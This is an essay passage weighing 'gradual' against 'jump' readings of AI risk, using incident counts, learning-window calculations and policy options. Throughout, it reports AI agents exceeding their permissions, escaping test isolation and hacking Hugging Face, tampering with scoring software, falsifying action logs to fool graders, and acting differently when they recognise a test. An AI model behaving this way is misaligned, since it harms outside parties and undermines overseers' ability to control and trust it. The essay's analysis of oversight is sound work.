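OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of a company acting on a warning before the public could be harmed. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

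Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, named two tests on which the model did worse than its predecessor. One measured whether it stayed within its permissions, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. Agents had exceeded their permissions at Hugging Face two months earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to take a decline seriously.

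The case easily passes three of the four tests, because OpenAI saw the problem, saw it while it was small, and changed its plans in response. The fourth is whether OpenAI found the cause, which is not publicly known. OpenAI also wrote the tests for its models, set the standard, and decided what should happen when a model fell short. A company under more commercial pressure could decide differently given the same test results. Shelving a product also doesn't remove the risks of using the model inside the company, where the July attack began.

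### Did severity rise in steps?

The losses in these cases grew from a box of eggs to a database, then to several organisations' secrets, then to the servers of a company that much of the AI industry depends on. But this progression comes partly from which cases are compared. A shopping mistake doesn't develop into an espionage campaign, and the two have different remedies.

A fairer comparison follows one kind of failure over time. In 2025, o3 tampered with scoring software but stayed inside the test. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access during internal use. The company found out when the model emailed one of its researchers. On 20 July, OpenAI announced that it had shut down an internal system after a model got out of its isolated environment, and the next day OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack.

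People inside the companies saw severity rise gradually. An OpenAI employee told Booth that, from outside, the attack felt like a big warning shot, but that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". The public had seen far fewer of those incidents, so the attack looked much more sudden to them.

Even the earlier steps that insiders could see did not clearly indicate the scale of what came next. The cheating METR described in 2025 involved single agents. In 2026, hundreds of agents divided up the work, shared discoveries and even risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. METR thinks they reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached even with much more time. Testing one agent at a time could not have revealed what the agents could do together.

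The interval between METR's report on o3 and the attack was also short, at about 400 days, but at METR's estimated pace, time horizons grew roughly eightfold in that time. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and adds that it "might be the last one we get".

The attack still meets the criterion of being smaller than what could follow. The immediate damage was limited, and the agents were trying to pass a test rather than to hurt anyone. Booth points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm.

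### What incident counts can show

Counting incidents seems like an obvious way to find out whether AI failures are becoming more common. The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, to which anyone can submit a case and which draws mainly on news reports. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in it for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. The number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

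recorded incidents = amount of use × failures per use × share of failures that people report

ChatGPT's users doubled in about a year over roughly the same period. If AI use grew at the same rate, failures per use multiplied by the share of failures reported must have fallen by about 22%, since 1.56 / 2 = 0.78. AI might have become safer per use even as the number of incidents rose, or people might have reported a smaller share of failures. We can't tell which from the count, and many entries, such as deepfakes, have nothing to do with ChatGPT.

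The share of failures that people report depends heavily on who is affected. Operator's mistake became famous because the customer was a newspaper columnist, and Lemkin's case did because he had a large following online. Someone without an audience might have complained to the company and heard no more about it. The espionage campaign became public because Anthropic chose to disclose it. Test results like those of o3 and GPT-6.1 Astra may never enter an incident database, because nobody was hurt, although they can be more informative than many cases that do.

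A count also gives the same weight to an unwanted grocery order and an attack by 700 agents, and it can include the same event more than once. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an incident monitor with AI-written summaries. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), dated 21 July, says that no customer data was stolen. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), from a month later, covers the attack again, but mentions data breaches and adds models from Meta and Anthropic. Anyone counting entries would record two incidents, with conflicting descriptions of the harm.

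These databases are still useful for finding out what kinds of failure have already happened. An engineer building a coding agent could search them for incidents of deleted files and find several. A database can show that a warning existed, but a low count of incidents is poor evidence that there was no problem.

### Models that recognise a test

Developers can avoid some of these problems by looking for failures in their own tests, where they control how often a model faces each situation. But a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. In September 2025 OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research published an experiment in which they trained o3 not to break rules covertly. The rate of covert rule-breaking fell from 13% to 0.4% across their tests. But the trained model also remarked more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found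 evidence that this awareness reduced the bad behaviour. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

METR told o3 that its work would help real scientists, but the researchers thought the story was probably contrived enough for the model to see through it. They therefore couldn't rule out that o3 would act differently if it believed the stakes were real.

Models can also behave worse when they recognise a test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were being tested, and many of them reasoned at length about how to satisfy the grader. OpenAI later found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems in the same test. A developer who tests a model without its normal safeguards may therefore see failures that customers would rarely encounter.

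Some agents also looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions, because they expected a grader to read it. METR found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 records, or roughly 7%. These were small trials, apparently meant to fool the automated grader rather than people, and the agents did not alter their private reasoning. But METR couldn't be sure it had caught the more skilful attempts.

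## What does each reading imply about learning from failures?

Small AI failures have been plentiful, so the dispute is now about whether people can learn enough from them before a severe one occurs. On the gradual reading, slow adoption gives people time to learn. On the jump reading, AI can become far more dangerous while institutions are still responding to the last failure.

The gradual reading has four premises:

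1. AI causes serious harm only when people deploy it in work that matters.
2. Organisations deploy it there only after it has proved reliable in less important work.
3. Dangerous flaws cause visible failures in that less important work.
4. Institutions correct the flaws before they give AI more responsibility.

If all four are true, people will learn from minor failures how to prevent severe ones. The jump reading has three premises:

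1. AI's abilities can grow a great deal in the time institutions take to respond to a failure.
2. That growth can turn a minor harm into a severe one without any careful organisation choosing to take the risk.
3. The lesson from the minor failure comes too late, or doesn't work on the more capable system.

If these are true, a severe failure can follow a minor one too quickly for anyone to prevent it, however clear the warning was.

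People can't rely on gradual learning if the jump reading is right about even one kind of severe harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay doesn't rule that out, because it offers only a median forecast, which can be correct even if there is a real chance of something much worse.

### Harm before release

Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis centres on the claim that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, so society doesn't need to worry as much about how fast companies develop it. The attack on Hugging Face is a serious counterexample, because OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta said in the weeks after the attack that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release.

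One could defend the gradual reading by defining deployment more broadly. *AGI is not a milestone* distinguishes a system's capability, meaning the tasks it can do, from its power, which depends on the environment people put it in. OpenAI gave its models some power when it let them run code on computers from which they managed to reach the internet, and one could call that a deployment. But OpenAI was still testing what the models could do, so it would have deployed them before they had proved reliable. If the testing doesn't count as deployment, then the harm came before deployment. One of the gradual reading's premises fails in either case.

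Employees can also adopt AI without asking their organisation. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. A hospital might spend months examining a tool for predicting sepsis but never examine the chatbot its doctors consult. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that most such use is mundane or just for a second opinion. That is reassuring as long as doctors keep checking what the chatbot tells them, but the 76% figure doesn't show how many did.

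The Knight First Amendment Institute essay admits that developers often miss faults that look obvious afterwards. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, behaved wildly in long conversations, apparently because its developers hadn't expected people to exchange more than a handful of messages with it. Google seems never to have tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures. New York City gave businesses a chatbot that told them to break the law. Public use exposed all three faults, and the essay says the stakes were fortunately low in the first two cases. These cases weaken the premise that organisations wait until systems are reliable before deploying them, but they support the premise that flaws show up in less important work.

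The first visible failure could still be very large if a single system reaches enough people. The essay describes a hypothetical agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale. It presents this mainly as a reason to prevent any one company from becoming so powerful. The scenario is also a reason to release new models to a few people first, since one OpenAI update has already changed which model millions of people use.

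### When small failures become rare

Greater reliability makes a given task safer, but it could also leave people with fewer failures to learn from as they trust AI with more. Suppose an agent fails once in every 100 tasks and each failure costs $100. Over 10,000 tasks, its owner sees 100 failures and loses $10,000. The next version fails once in every 1,000 tasks, so the owner gives it work in which each failure costs $100,000. Over another 10,000 tasks, the owner sees only ten failures but loses $1 million.

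These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how much the owner raises the stakes. If each failure of the new agent cost less than $1,000, total losses would fall. But people may raise the stakes faster than reliability improves, especially if they judge an agent by how long it has gone without a visible mistake.

This problem is worse for the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which predicts that market forces will keep people in control, because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be profitable. Second Thoughts points out that AI may become less error-prone, and that people will then be tempted to supervise it less. Companies would then have less commercial reason for caution just as they were giving AI more consequential work.

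The essay proposes controls that don't require a person to approve every action, since that person is likely to end up approving everything automatically. A company can audit a system regularly, give it access only to what it needs, and make its actions reversible. These measures don't depend on frequent failures, but they cost money, and a manager who hasn't seen a failure for a year may find the expense hard to justify.

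### How long institutions have to learn

The speed of AI progress matters most for the premise that institutions respond in time. The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose a minor failure reveals a flaw, and the same flaw could do severe harm once AI can complete tasks eight times as long, which takes three doublings. If severe harm is *n* doublings away and each doubling takes *d* months, the learning window in months is

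*W* = *n* × *d*

Institutions have 21 months to learn if the doubling time is seven months, and 13 if it is 4.3 months. A response that takes 16 months arrives five months early in the first case and three months late in the second.

The two doubling times are METR's estimates, and 16 months is roughly the time between the o1 preview and California's law taking effect. The three doublings are an assumption, because nobody has measured how much more capable AI has to become before a given flaw turns dangerous. The answer must differ greatly between, for example, unwanted purchases and hacking. The length of task that an AI system can complete may also be a poor guide to how much harm it can do.

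| Doublings between minor and severe harm | Window if doubling takes 7 months | Window if doubling takes 4.3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 months | 9 months |
| 3 | 21 months | 13 months |
| 4 | 28 months | 17 months |

The faster pace changes whether a 16-month response succeeds only if severe harm is between about 2.3 and 3.7 doublings away. At two doublings the response fails at either pace, and at four it succeeds at either pace. Even at three doublings the result is uncertain, because METR's estimate is uncertain. At the slow end of the estimate's confidence interval, three doublings take 483 days, a week longer than California's 476-day response, so the response would succeed.

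A jump would shorten the window even if the doubling time stayed the same. If a jump like the one in 2024, worth 8 to 18 months of progress, came just after the minor failure, the window would shrink from 21 months to between 3 and 13, and a response that takes 16 months would come too late.

Faster institutions would also change the result. The 71 days that PHP's developers took would fit within every window in the table, and AI companies have often changed their own products within weeks. But lessons that have to reach a whole industry are harder to apply quickly, because they may need a law or a common standard.

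At the faster pace, an organisation that insists on an 80% success rate has to wait about 16 months longer than one that accepts 50%. If severe harm could come only through such careful adopters, the 13-month window would grow to about 29 months, and California's response would be in time after all. The gradual reading can therefore hold even if progress is much faster, provided that harm has to wait for careful adopters. That condition could fail in three ways.

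### Attackers

In their 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan say that their argument about misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. The argument doesn't rely on slow diffusion, because attackers don't have to wait for any organisation to adopt AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan see software security as an encouraging precedent. Automated tools have for years found weaknesses on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders gained more from them, partly because they had better access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier changes in computing were painful. When malicious software first spread through networks, attackers had the advantage for a time, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

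For this kind of harm, slow adoption can be dangerous. A criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, but a school or hospital has to find the money and staff to use it for defence. The obstacles that delay an AI accident inside a hospital also delay its protection against AI-assisted attacks. Many servers may never receive even a free fix, as the PHP case showed.

According to the same reply, biological attacks leave more time because an attacker also has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and learn practical skills that are hard to pick up from text. Governments can act at each of those steps, for example by screening orders for synthetic biological material. The first premise of the gradual reading is therefore weakest for attacks carried out entirely in software.

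### Use inside AI companies

The AI Futures Project expects AI's early importance to come mostly from its use by AI companies themselves, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use their own models and don't have to wait for a public release. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay does not analyse military AI, so it offers no argument that armed forces will adopt AI slowly.

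AI companies already rely heavily on AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that in May Anthropic said its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company added to its software. He is wary of larger claims about how much AI speeds up research. METR's report, with its best evidence redacted, came out shortly before Anthropic's planned stock-market listing, at which the company was seeking a $1.4 trillion valuation. The redactions and timing are good reasons to doubt the exact size of the speed-up, but not strong reasons to doubt that the company uses AI for most of its programming.

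Heavy use is still different from use without supervision. In a 2026 note on Anthropic's chart of how far it has automated its work, Narayanan points out that the highest level, which he takes to mean full autonomy over a task, was at 0%. He expects companies to hand over every task they can specify clearly, while people do the less easily defined work in between. People would then slow the process down, which he thinks is good because it gives them enough opportunities to notice problems and stay in control.

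The Hugging Face attack shows that such opportunities are not enough. A company can have people at every important stage and still miss a warning, as OpenAI did, if none of them has all the relevant information.

### AI that speeds up AI research

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same work faster. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965, in a passage that Salvaggio quotes, that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, which would cause an "intelligence explosion". In 2025 the AI Futures Project expected this process to begin within two to ten years.

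Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the loop would produce superintelligence, because many of the limits on AI are outside the system. An AI that improves its own design still can't run a drug trial faster than patients respond to the drug, or make a legislature change a law. The AI Futures Project replies that AI learns slowly from the real world today because it needs so much data, and that this could change. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop, but a teenager learns to drive in a few months of occasional practice. If AI could learn as efficiently as a teenager, it would need far less real-world experience, but this wouldn't shorten delays from law or biology.

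Narayanan and Kapoor make their largest concession about recursive self-improvement. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they accept that it may be possible and could bring "some discontinuities in impact", even if wider diffusion remained slow. They therefore want systems that would give early warning of it. In a footnote to their later guide, they add that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

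In his note, Narayanan tries to separate this possibility from what companies have achieved so far. A company can automate tasks without automating the whole process, and neither guarantees faster progress or a self-sustaining loop. He compares AI research with software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. Those companies release software somewhat faster, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear whether their customers are better off.

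Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Kapoor and colleagues had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research and write papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. But METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast suggests that AI can speed up progress considerably before it can do such research alone. The learning window would then shrink long before the loop was complete. If time horizons across the industry also began to double twice as fast, the 13-month window in the illustration would fall to six and a half months.

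### Can anything count against the normal-technology view?

Narayanan and Kapoor maintain that a new breakthrough should not count against the normal-technology view, which raises the question of what should. A theory about AI's effects can reasonably survive a surprising test score. But they also say that the core of their view, the long causal chain between a capability and its effects on society, seems almost tautological to many readers. Because the chain has no stated length, it is compatible with nearly any speed of change, so the causal framework alone is very hard to refute.

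Second Thoughts reduces the view to one prediction and one choice. The prediction is that there is no fast route to AI so general and intelligent that it breaks the pattern of earlier technologies. The choice is that people will keep supervising AI and won't neglect other safety measures. Only the prediction can be false in the ordinary sense. If people stopped supervising AI and disaster followed, the disaster could be explained by society ignoring the paper's advice. Second Thoughts accepts this and describes the view as a prescription as much as a prediction.

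The Knight First Amendment Institute essay does make more specific predictions, as tests of whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. One is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. The essay argues that chance limits how well anyone can predict such events, and that the best people are already close to that limit. The AI Futures Project objects that people have repeatedly beaten earlier limits. Superforecasters outperformed professional pundits, and teams with better methods then outperformed superforecasters, so it sees no reason why progress should stop at the current human record.

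Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a statistical tie between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. On questions from May to August, the professionals led by only 0.26 points per question, whereas in spring 2025 the gap had been 20 points. The prediction has survived so far, because AI has not taken a meaningful lead. But both camps could have expected a tie at some point, the Princeton authors because people and AI would reach the same limit, and their critics because AI would have to draw level before it moved ahead. If AI teams took a large lead and kept it, the prediction would be wrong.

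Even then, people could dispute the human side of the comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor count the tools people have mastered, including AI, as part of human ability. If the human team could use the same AI systems as its opponents, it would be almost impossible for AI to beat it by much. The prediction therefore depends on the condition that people get only simple tools.

Their other prediction of this kind is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. This will be hard to test, because an experiment that made people seriously harm themselves would be unethical. One study discussed in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay asked people to give up a £20 bonus to charity. Many people would do that willingly, so persuading them to do it is weak evidence that AI could talk someone into a dangerous act.

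Some of their expectations are easier to check. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would be much like 2025. By late 2026 this described employment fairly well, but mathematics and software security poorly. The essay also calls the adoption rate of new AI applications a key metric, because regulators may be unable to intervene if AI spreads rapidly through consequential work. It does not say what rate would be too fast, so each side can continue to describe the same figures as fast or slow.

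Narayanan and Kapoor are trying to make their view easier to test. In 2025 they planned to turn their project for evaluating agents into an early-warning system, and said their theses would come under more strain as agents became capable enough for transformative uses. In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues announced a new research organisation that will repeatedly test whether agents can do open-ended AI research. If expert reviewers begin to accept the agents' papers but adoption stays slow, that will be much better evidence for the normal-technology view than slow adoption of weaker systems.

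### Resilience or precaution

Derek Thompson agrees with the normal-technology view that AI has so far affected jobs slowly, but he disagrees that society can treat its risks as normal. He argues that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its developers don't foresee, and he thinks this can justify "extraordinary" regulation to stop companies selling products that are too dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, so Thompson can consistently accept one and reject the other.

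In their reply on the Knight First Amendment Institute website, they call an intervention extraordinary if it restricts people before there is evidence of harm, burdens companies instead of the criminals who misuse their products, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. An intervention that does more of these things needs a stronger justification. They consider testing before release fairly mild and accept that it could give defenders time to prepare.

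They oppose a lasting attempt to keep powerful AI from spreading. Controls on nuclear weapons work to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, but the methods for building AI are widely known, and determined rivals can match leading models within months. To stop the spread, a government would have to license models, ban some downloadable ones, and tighten its rules as training became cheaper. The United States once tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later governments undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

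Their alternative is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments could pay people to find faults in public systems, help hospitals and power companies test their defences with AI, and require organisations to report failures. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have invested too little in such work, and that the US federal government had taken no concrete action even on transparency and auditing, which both camps support. That inaction is evidence against their own argument, because gradual learning requires institutions that respond to failures.

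They also say that limiting the spread of AI would gain a few months at most, and conclude that resilience should be the priority. But in the illustration with a 13-month window, the response was only three months late. A few more months could therefore be decisive, though they would be worth very little unless defenders used them well.

Restrictions can also weaken the defenders. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face could not use leading OpenAI or Anthropic models to defend itself during the July attack, and had to use Chinese ones. The US government had made the companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release. Those limits were meant to prevent attacks, but this attack came from models running inside a company's own test.

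The AI Futures Project has a different objection, about how to act when nobody knows the size of a risk. A standard rule says that a restriction that costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L*, which has a probability *p*, is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > *C*

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay rejects this approach for AI catastrophes because there are no similar past events to estimate *p* from, and because a restriction might increase the danger. The AI Futures Project agrees that *p* is hard to estimate but argues that ignoring the risk amounts to setting it at zero. It compares this with early March 2020, when some people dismissed a severe coronavirus pandemic as unlikely although infections were growing exponentially. The comparison is a little unfair to the essay, since resilience is a way of preparing for uncertain risks. It is a stronger argument against anyone who wants proof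 of danger before accepting a burdensome precaution.

| Policy | If institutions can learn in time | If AI can leap ahead of them |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of incidents | Provides the lessons that prevent larger failures | Helps only if someone can act on reports within weeks or months |
| Stronger defences for hospitals, schools and power grids | The main protection against misuse | Limits the damage, but may not stop much more capable systems |
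| Testing before release | A modest cost for extra information | Gains time, but can itself cause harm if the test environment is insecure |
| Limits on who can obtain powerful models | Concentrates power and deprives defenders of tools | May gain a few valuable months, but is hard to enforce |
| Monitoring of AI research inside companies | Cheap insurance | Could give the only early warning |

Incident reporting and monitoring are useful on either reading, but current rules are poorly designed for both. California's SB 53, for example, covers a loss of control that kills or injures anyone, but not most failures that cause only a loss of money or data. Those are the small failures people would learn from if the gradual reading is right. If the jump reading is right, a report made only after someone has been hurt may come too late to serve as a warning. A broader duty to report would produce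 many more reports, and someone would need the staff and technical knowledge to read them.

Monitoring could focus on the point at which AI research no longer needs people. Narayanan suggests that a fully closed loop of AI improving AI would be a better target for regulation than the amount of training computation, because that is where people could lose control. The AI Futures Project also expects that loop to be the turning point, and regards control of AI systems as most useful before it, while people still have time to find better methods. To enforce a rule against closing the loop, governments would need to know what companies are doing with their unreleased models.
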